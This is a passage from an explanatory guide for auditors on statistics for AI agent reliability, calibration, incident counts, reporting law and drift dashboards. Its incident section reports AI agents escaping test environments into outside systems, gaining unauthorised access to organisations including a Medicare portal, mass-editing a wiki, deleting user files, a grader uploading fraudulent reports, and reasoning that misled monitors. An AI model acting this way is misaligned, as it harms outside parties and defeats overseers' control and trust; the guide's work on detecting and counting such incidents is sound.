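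Yao and colleagues tested agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. On the shop tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

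Newer models still show large gaps between average and repeatable success. Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and had a pass^20 of 47.5%, while the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs and had a pass^20 of 17.6%. The two models therefore differed by 9 points in average success but by 30 points in repeatable success. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% in all 20 runs.

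Repeated runs measure consistency only on the tasks in the test. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the variance of an average pass rate is

(τ² + σ²/N) ÷ M,

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs per task, τ² the variance between tasks in their true success rates, and σ² the average variance between single runs of the same task. As with other test scores, more runs are therefore no substitute for more tasks.

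An average consistency score can hide which tasks an agent handles more or less reliably after an update. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore counts the tasks that move in each direction between "solved every time" and "not solved every time", and tests whether the two counts differ by more than chance would explain. It also investigates three possible causes of inconsistency: randomness in the model or its environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. An operator can fix ambiguous instructions without changing the model.

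### Reliability and capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, is the most detailed study of agent reliability so far. It takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metrics | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, use of resources | Five runs of each task |
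| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change ÷ ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | A language model reviews each run |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs per task, a task with five successes or five failures scores 1, and one with four successes scores 0.36. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, so the score means little without accuracy. The score also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average 0.2 with five runs and approach zero with more.

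The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku in early 2024 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. They used 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 airline tasks that contained errors. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

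Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The table compares the least and most accurate agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
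| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |

How far reliability lagged depends partly on the scales, because a score that starts at 0.69 has less room to rise than one that starts at 16.7%. The six most reliable agents on the dashboard are also the six most accurate, so capability and reliability are clearly related. The separate metrics give stronger evidence that reliability lagged. Consistency barely differs between these two agents, and the more accurate one is no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

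Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect agent would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. They also address the objection that consistency is not always desirable, for instance in a brainstorming tool, and reply that users can leave out metrics that do not suit their purpose.

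The study covers only two benchmarks. It also removed much of the randomness from models that allow this, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in use. An early version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero outcome consistency to any task with mixed results, so auditors should not rely on figures from that version.

Its finding that agents cope well with tool faults needs particular caution. The test software injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the study's pseudocode it retried each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. The agent would therefore have seen only about 2% of calls fail. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test in which up to 60% of calls returned an error or a delay. The chance of at least one success in three runs hardly changed, but the chance of success in all three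 fell sharply.

Another follow-up found a closer link between accuracy and consistency. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on five OpenAI models several times on 39 tasks that involved reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent, but five agents are too few to establish whether accuracy and consistency generally rise together.

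Reliability also depends on the software around the model. A review on PREreview praised the Princeton study but noted that developers improve reliability mainly through retries, fallbacks and human checkpoints, whose effects the study did not examine. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was 94.9% accurate with one set of agent software and 51.3% with another. Claims about reliability should therefore name the software as well as the model.

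*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of the Princeton metrics but sets a minimum result for each before testing begins, rather than combining them into one score. This suits an audit better because a high robustness score cannot make up for poor consistency.

### Calibration and when to intervene

An operator cannot review every answer, so it helps if the system flags the doubtful ones. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

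To measure calibration, testers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The table shows results for a hypothetical agent that handled 1,000 insurance claims.

| Confidence group | Claims | Average confidence | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 95% | 540 | 90% |
| Medium | 300 | 75% | 180 | 60% |
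| Low | 100 | 40% | 30 | 30% |

The gaps are 5, 15 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is their average weighted by the number of claims, which is 8.5 points. Rabanser and colleagues subtract this error from 1, so the agent would score 0.915.

If the insurer lets high-confidence claims through and has staff check the other 400, the staff will see 190 of the agent's 250 mistakes. The other 60 will go through unchecked, twice as many as the stated confidence of 95% implies. The insurer should therefore base its cut-off on the agent's measured accuracy, not its stated confidence.

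An agent's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check only if it discriminates between successes and failures. Discrimination can be measured with the same AUC used for membership inference, which here is the probability that a random success has a higher confidence than a random failure. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue about which answers are wrong.

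The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Rabanser and colleagues again subtract it from 1. Accuracy also affects the score. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence scores 0.91, while one that is right half the time and always reports 50% scores 0.75, although each reports the same confidence for its right and wrong answers.

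In the Princeton study, recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than older ones. But on τ-bench all the agents were overconfident, and for most of them, choosing answers by confidence was no better than choosing at random. Nadgir and colleagues found underconfidence instead. Their agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and again their confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. An operator who set a confidence cut-off of 80% would probably have sent most of that correct work to human reviewers. Operators therefore cannot use calibration measured on one kind of task to set the cut-off for another.

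An agent can also ask for help before it acts. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that common product metrics, such as task completion rate, penalise agents for asking questions, even justified ones. If the insurer's agent passes 50 unclear claims to staff, those count as 50 failures in the completion rate, whereas an agent that guesses all 50 appears to have completed them. Auditors should ask for a separate count of handovers and the share that reviewers considered necessary.

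## Counting incidents

Robustness and privacy indicators mostly come from tests that an auditor or provider chose to run. An incident count instead records how often something went wrong, such as an agent deleting a customer's database or breaking into another organisation's systems. A figure such as "three incidents last quarter" needs explanation because the count can change greatly while the system stays the same.

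### The parts of a count

Apart from the system's behaviour, four things determine how many incidents a provider reports:

- the definition, which settles which events count;
- the chance of detection, which is the share of those events that anyone notices;
- the willingness to report, which is the share of noticed events that the provider discloses;
- exposure, the amount of use (sessions, hours or miles) that the count covers.

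On average,

reported incidents = exposure × events per unit of use × share detected × share of detected events reported.

The definition affects the second factor because a broader definition includes more events. Suppose an assistant handles 2 million sessions a quarter, and five events per million sessions meet the definition. The provider detects half of these ten events and reports 60% of those, so it reports three. The table shows the average count after different changes.

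| Change | Reported incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The definition also covers attempts that a safeguard stopped (15 events per million sessions) | 9 |
| The provider detects 90% of events | 5.4 |
| The provider reports every event it detects | 5 |
| Use doubles to 4 million sessions | 6 |
| All four changes | 54 |

The assistant is equally safe in every row. A steady count can also hide a decline in safety. If events became twice as common while the provider detected half the share of them that it did before, it would still report three.

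### Intervals for counts

Counts also vary by chance. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly c incidents is e^(−λ) × λᶜ ÷ c!, where λ is the expected number of incidents.

For a count of three, the 95% interval for λ runs from 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower limit, three or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, three or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing both limits by 2 million sessions gives about 0.3 to 4.4 incidents per million sessions. For a count of zero, the rule of three gives the upper limit.

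This interval describes reported incidents only. In the example, the true rate is five per million, which is above the whole interval because the provider missed or withheld seven of the ten events.

Suppose the count rises from three to seven in the next quarter, with the same number of sessions. If nothing has changed, each of the ten incidents was equally likely to fall in either quarter, like ten tosses of a coin. A split at least as uneven as seven to three then has a probability of about 34% (the p-value), so the rise is not clear evidence of a change. The second count would have to reach 12 for the p-value to fall below 5%. A rise from 30 to 70 would be strong evidence, with a p-value below 0.01%.

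If the number of sessions had doubled as well, the rate would have risen only from 1.5 to 1.75 per million. These calculations also assume that the incidents are unrelated. One faulty update can cause dozens of failures in an hour, so an auditor should ask how many separate causes produced the incidents counted.

### Incidents that nobody had noticed

Several cases from 2026 show how much incident counts depend on detection. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 old test runs found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

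Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time it published the report had not noticed anything, so a count taken on 22 July would have been zero.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The scan flagged all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works. But with four detections out of four, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate extends down to about 51%, and the scan may do worse on kinds of incident that its designers have not seen.

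The same events give different totals depending on whether a provider counts incidents, test runs or affected systems. The first three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs attacked the same organisation. In another incident, 15 outside systems ran harmful code from the model. An auditor should check which unit the provider uses.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about 21 per million, with an interval of roughly 4 to 62. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 0.008 per million, about 2,500 times lower. The larger set includes many transcripts from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, where a break-in was much less likely. The smaller denominator is more informative because Anthropic chose runs in which Claude could have reached the internet.

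Anthropic's four incidents do not include one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which its internet access was intentional. A count of all the times Claude models have acted without authorisation in tests would need to include this incident.

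### Delays in detection and disclosure

On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosures page listed 19 incidents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them.

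The number of published cases therefore more than tripled in a month, mainly because OpenAI disclosed older events. Cases would surge in the autumn if charted by date of publication, but peak in early summer if charted by date of occurrence. The early summer peak may partly reflect heavier testing in those months, or the extra time reviewers have had to search them. When incidents take months to find, counts for the most recent months are too low at first.

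The 19 cases at OpenAI and four at Anthropic do not show that OpenAI's models behave worse. OpenAI's list covers misalignment, in which a model fails to follow instructions or takes actions its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. One case is an automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. Anthropic's four cases all involve unauthorised access to outside systems. A fair comparison would need the same definition of an incident, equally thorough searches and the number of runs at each company.

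OpenAI also left out at least one known case, in which its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes the report by outside researchers that made the case public. Reporting only new kinds of behaviour may suit researchers, but the resulting count cannot be used to estimate how often each kind occurs.

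The breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics shows where delays arise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
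| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes a wait of nearly three months before OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the incident and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and quicker decisions about disclosure would shorten the second. There was a further delay within the government, where the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

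### Legal definitions and deadlines

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, both require companies to report certain incidents. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the EU duty for providers of high-risk systems. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, while SB 53 also covers some dangerous model behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone.

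| | AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that evades its controls and materially increases catastrophic risk |
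| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |

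SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States would not cover events such as OpenAI's. The category for deception comes closest to covering them, but it would not include an agent that breaks into an outside website without deceiving its developer.

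Article 73 has been slower to take effect. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025, and Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, when the reporting duty was originally due to start. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the duties for high-risk systems that the EU has since postponed, so the first mandatory reports are probably not due before December 2027. Some reports will then go to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority because, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

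Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The EU's code of practice for these models gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The reports go to authorities, not the public. The wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories, because it caused no clear security breach or measurable harm.

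All these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, it would have expired by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI contacted the agency. But the limit would not have covered the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI learned of the breach. A company with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and report very few incidents.

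### Public collections

Companies send most mandatory reports to authorities in confidence, so researchers often rely on public collections. In the AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, editors group news reports and other submissions about the same event into one numbered incident. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws on news articles and uses AI to label them. It separates "incidents", in which harm has occurred, from "hazards", in which harm is plausible. In July 2026, the OECD classified *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident because users had lost files and whole databases. *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025)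 is an OECD hazard entry about a company's warning. A combined total of incidents and hazards therefore counts actual data loss and warnings about future risks as the same kind of event.

The monitor's entries also differ in scope. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry that covers breaches at several companies, including Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal. Counting entries would therefore give several breaches the same weight as one warning.

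Both collections depend on press coverage, so they contain few incidents known only to the company involved and tend to include more about famous companies and English-speaking countries. When newspapers become more interested in AI, the totals rise even if AI systems behave no worse. Neither collection records how much people used each system, so readers can't calculate incident rates from them.

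Collections from social media have a similar weakness. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The reported fivefold rise in cases over six months coincided with the release of new models and agent software. Some of the rise may reflect worse behaviour, but people were probably also using agents more, and users are more likely to post a strange conversation than an ordinary one. The 698 cases show that such behaviour occurs outside laboratories, but they cannot be used to estimate its frequency.

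METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines public reports, METR's own tests and cases that companies shared anonymously. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

### Crash reporting for automated vehicles

The United States has a more mature incident-reporting system for automated vehicles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The rule also covers driver-assistance systems that control both steering and speed while a person supervises.

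NHTSA defines a reportable crash by facts that are fairly easy to check. Under the June 2025 version of its rule, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Operators of automated driving systems must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes if they expect the damage to exceed $1,000. Companies must report a crash whether or not their vehicle was at fault.

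The published data include no miles for each company, and NHTSA warns that its counts are therefore not rates. Anyone who wants a rate has to obtain the miles elsewhere, for instance from the mileage that Waymo publishes. Even with the mileage, three kinds of comparison can fail:

- Manufacturers detect crashes differently. In NHTSA's first release, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of 392 crashes with driver assistance. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically, while some other manufacturers depended more on customers' complaints.
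- Companies report minor crashes that human drivers might never report to the police, so a comparison with police records makes automated vehicles look more dangerous than they are.
- Counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable. The $1,000 threshold was new, and it removed some minor crashes from the data.

There is still no equally simple rule for when to report an incident involving an AI agent. One option is to report any unauthorised change to a system outside the test or task, whatever the cause. This would avoid arguments over whether the incident was misalignment or an operational error, which companies can change their minds about. Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, then concluded that biased reasoning and recklessness by the models had also played a part.

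Agents also have no natural unit of exposure comparable to the mile. A session may be a single question or, as in Anthropic's incidents, a run of 10 to 34 hours, so hours of autonomous work or the number of actions would measure exposure better than sessions do.

### When a rising count is bad news

A rising count can be a good sign, because a provider finds and discloses more incidents when it reviews more transcripts, makes reporting easier or stops excluding embarrassing cases. Anthropic's count rose from zero to four because it searched old records and found incidents that had already happened. A provider that reports no incidents may not be looking for them. An auditor who treats every increase as a failure would discourage the searches that reveal problems.

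A provider can use better detection to excuse almost any increase in reported incidents. But better detection doesn't make the incidents it reveals less harmful, and it is concerning that they went unnoticed before. Growth in use is also an incomplete excuse. If use doubles and the incident rate per session stays the same, each session is as safe as before, but about twice as many people suffer harm. Auditors therefore need the rate to assess the safety of each session and the count to assess total harm.

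Four companion figures help an auditor distinguish better reporting from worse behaviour.

| Figure | If detection or reporting improved | If the system became less safe |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Most additional incidents are minor | Severe incidents rise too |
| Time to detection | Falls for new incidents | Stays the same or rises |
| Time to report | Falls if the provider has become more open | Need not change |
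| Near misses | Rise faster than harmful incidents | Rise together with harmful incidents |

Each figure has exceptions. The assumption behind the first row is that people notice severe incidents anyway, but the break-ins of 2026 went undetected for weeks or months. A review of old records temporarily raises the average time to detection because it adds incidents that are already months old. An auditor should therefore group incidents by the date they occurred and ask separately about those the provider found through routine monitoring.

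Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common than harmful incidents, so counting them gives an earlier and more precise signal. The count also depends more on how the events are defined. If a safeguard blocks a thousand attempts to delete files, the provider may record a thousand near misses, one or none. A rise in blocked attempts with no change in harm may show that the safeguard works, but it may also mean that the model is attempting more harmful actions.

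The provider can also measure detection directly by planting harmless test incidents in its logs and counting how many its monitors flag. If the monitors catch 30 of 50, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. The planted incidents have to resemble real ones, including those that are hard to spot. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on its three original incidents. The monitors would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most because the model's reasoning was misleading.

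Auditors can also compare two independent sources of reports to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose monitoring finds eight incidents, customers report six, and four appear on both lists. Monitoring caught four of the six incidents that customers reported, or two thirds. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 12 (8 ÷ ⅔). The two lists contain ten different incidents, so about two are probably missing from both. Some incidents are likely to be easy for both monitors and customers to notice, in which case the true number missing is higher.

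## Building a dashboard for auditors

A dashboard shows a system's indicators side by side, usually with their recent history and thresholds. Engineers use dashboards to decide what to fix, while auditors use them to decide which claims the evidence supports, so auditors need more explanation of each figure than the engineers who produced it.

### From a claim to an action

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks at photos they upload and issues refunds. The company can build each row of its dashboard in five steps:

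1. **Write the claim.** For example: "Version 4.1 of the assistant gives a valid answer on time to at least 90% of requests."
2. **Choose an indicator that could prove the claim false.** Availability would not work here, because a prompt but wrong answer counts as a success. The valid-answer rate would.
3. **Name the data source and an owner.** The sources are the request log and a weekly random sample of answers that reviewers grade. The owner is the person who must explain the figure and act on it.
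4. **Set the acceptance and alert thresholds separately.** The acceptance threshold is the claim's 90%. The company might set the alert threshold at 94%, so that staff can investigate a decline before the claim becomes false.
5. **Fix the action that each threshold triggers.** Below 94%, the support team looks for the cause within two working days. Below 90%, the company withdraws the claim, and a named manager decides whether the assistant stays in service.

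Owotogbe and colleagues likewise advise auditors to start from a claim instead of from whatever test is available. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at workshops held by the US standards agency NIST warned of the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to find. Among other problems from the workshops, it also reports uncertainty about what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly, which Step 5 is meant to settle in advance.

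The alert threshold depends on how many false alarms the staff can handle. If the true valid-answer rate is 95% and the dashboard samples 1,000 answers a week, a threshold of 94% will raise a false alarm in about 7% of weeks, or three or four times a year. A threshold of 95% would raise one in nearly half of all weeks.

### What each entry should include

Every entry on the dashboard should state:

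- the value;
- the sample size;
- the confidence interval, or a note that the figure covers every case;
- the system version, including settings and safeguards;
- the test conditions, such as the attacker's access and number of attempts;
- the date of the measurement;
- the date or event after which the result expires.

Dashboards often omit uncertainty intervals. One NIST workshop participant described the recording of uncertainty in monitoring as "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". If results have no expiry date, a two-year-old attack test can look as current as yesterday's availability figure.

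### An example dashboard

The table shows the invented assistant's dashboard on 1 December 2026. Most of its figures come from the worked examples in earlier sections. The company released version 4.1 on 1 September, after retraining the model on newer customer conversations.

| Indicator and conditions | Accept if | Alert if | Result (95% interval) | Sample | Version and date | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
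| Photo filter under attack (ℓ∞, ε = 4/255) | Certified accuracy at least 35% | Accuracy under attack below 50% | Certified: 41.0% (38.0% to 44.1%); under attack: 54.0% (50.9% to 57.1%) | 1,000 photos | 4.1, October | April 2027 |
| Prompt injection, one attempt (ASR@1) | At most 3% | Above 2.5% | 2.3% after correction for judge error (0% to 4.1%) | 1,000 attacks | 4.1, October | January 2027 |
| Membership inference (TPR at 0.1% FPR) | At most 1% | Above 0.5% | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) | 10,000 members, 10,000 non-members | 4.1, October | At next retraining |
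| Customers whose details a tester extracted | At most 0.1% | Any | 0% (0% to 0.03%) | 10,000 customers | 4.0, May | At next retraining |
| Availability by requests | At least 99.9% | Burn rate above 14.4 | 99.86% (all requests) | 4.32 million requests | 4.1, November | End of December |
| Valid-answer rate | At least 90% | Below 94% | 93.9% (92.2% to 95.2%) | 1,000 graded answers | 4.1, last week of November | After one week |
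| Refund tasks solved eight times out of eight (pass^8) | At least 60% | Below 65% | 43% (38% to 48%) | 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 4.1, October | January 2027 |
| Serious incidents per million sessions | At most 5 | Any incident | 1.5 (0.3 to 4.4) | 3 incidents in 2 million sessions | 4.1, September to November | End of February 2027 |
| Drift in request topics (stability index) | No claim | Above 0.10 | 0.04 | 1,000 requests in each period | 4.1, November against September | End of December |

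The company makes no claim about differential privacy, so the dashboard has no row for it.

An auditor could accept two of the claims, because the entire interval for the photo filter's certified accuracy is above 35% and the entire interval for the valid-answer rate is above 90%. The valid-answer rate has fallen just below its alert threshold, so the support team must investigate even though the claim is still supported.

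In three rows, the measurements contradict the claims. The membership attack identified at least 2.7% of members, although the promised maximum was 1%. Availability missed its target in November because of a one-hour outage. On refund tasks, the whole interval for pass^8 is below 60%, although the assistant succeeded in 90% of single runs.

The prompt injection result is 2.3%, but the true rate could be as high as 4.1% given the judge's possible errors, and sampling error would widen the range further. The claim that the rate is below the 3% limit is therefore unproven. The interval in the incident row ends at 4.4 per million, below the limit of 5, but it covers only the incidents that the company noticed. If planted test incidents show that the monitors catch 60% of events, the upper end rises to about 7.3, and this claim is unproven too.

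The extraction row has the best result in the table, but that result is not reliable evidence about the current assistant. The test used version 4.0, and the result expired when the company retrained the model. A dashboard that showed only a green light for "0% extracted" would not show that the result had expired.

Reading rows together also helps. The drift row reflects a rise in refund requests from 50% to 60% of all requests. The assistant handles refunds inconsistently, so the failure in the pass^8 row now affects more customers.

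### Continuous measurements and periodic tests

Software can continuously update the rows for availability, drift and incidents, because the data come from ordinary use. People or another model must grade answers to measure the valid-answer rate, but a weekly sample is enough.

Attack and privacy tests need a separate effort. An outside team may take weeks to design an adaptive attack, and a membership inference test may require hundreds of shadow models. Live data cannot replace these tests. A filter's log records the injections it blocked but omits attacks that succeeded unnoticed, so the company cannot calculate an attack success rate from it.

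When to repeat a test depends on what could make its result wrong. Retraining a model makes an old leakage result obsolete, and a better attack may reveal more leakage from the same weights, but a change in customer behaviour doesn't affect how much those weights leak. Resistance to prompt injection can change without retraining, for instance when the company gives the assistant a new tool or edits its instructions. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend new assessments at planned intervals and after important changes, and one of the practitioners they surveyed warned against reassessing after every minor change. Permission to issue larger refunds, for example, is important enough to justify another attack test, unlike a new colour for the chat window.

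Rao and colleagues list as open questions how often to monitor and whether dates or events should determine the frequency. The example dashboard uses both dates and events.

### Drift and the population stability index

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Operators often track the incoming data because they cannot yet measure performance. A bank that predicts whether customers will repay their loans may have to wait 12 months to find out if it was right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how banks use measures of drift as an early warning in the meantime.

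The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator divides the data into categories and compares each category's current share, p, with its share in a reference period, q:

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q).

No term can be negative, because p − q and ln(p ÷ q) always have the same sign. If the shares do not change, the index is zero. In the example, refund requests rose from 50% to 60% of the total and all other requests fell from 50% to 40%, so

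PSI = 0.1 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04.

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate change, and 0.25 or more a significant one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, sets the highest cut-off at 0.2 instead of 0.25. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the cut-offs have no basis in statistical theory, because the rate of false alarms depends on the sample sizes and the number of categories.

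Ba builds on a calibrated test from earlier work. With n records in one period, m in the other, r categories and no drift, the quantity

nm ÷ (n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. For two categories, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 1,000 requests in each period, an index of 0.04 gives about 20, which is very strong evidence of a real change. With 100 requests in each period, it gives about 2, which could easily be chance. The rule of thumb would call both "little change".

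Small batches cause the opposite problem. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated an operator who checked a dataset of personal incomes every day for 30 days, with an alert threshold of 0.2 and no drift. With 50 records a day, the index triggered an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records, it did so on 1.6 days on average, and with 300 or more it never did. For Singh's ten data categories and a batch of 50, Ba's formula gives an average index of about 0.18 from chance alone, so frequent alarms were almost inevitable. Engineers who receive false alarms every day begin to ignore or disable them.

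A detector that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real drift. One of the other methods in Singh's experiment raised almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift Singh introduced. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes a monitor for clinical risk models, reports a similar trade-off. At one setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after an average delay of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. A stricter setting eliminated the false alarms in one group of patients, but a high threshold can leave a degraded model in use for longer. *KAISEN* therefore does not recommend a default threshold and advises operators to choose an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance.

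A statistical test is not enough by itself either, because with very large samples it flags trivial changes. If an operator compares two periods of a million requests each, a rise from 50% to 50.5% is highly significant, although the index is only 0.0001. An auditor should ask for both the test result and the size of the change.

Even a large, real change in the index does not show that the system has become less accurate. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new lender that checks the credit of a whole population for marketing. A model in which recent credit checks raise the risk score would then rate everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Two real shifts can also cancel out in a model's average prediction, so a stable average doesn't rule out drift. A drift alert is a reason to grade a new sample of answers, and those grades can support or contradict a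 claim about accuracy.

### Burn-rate alerts

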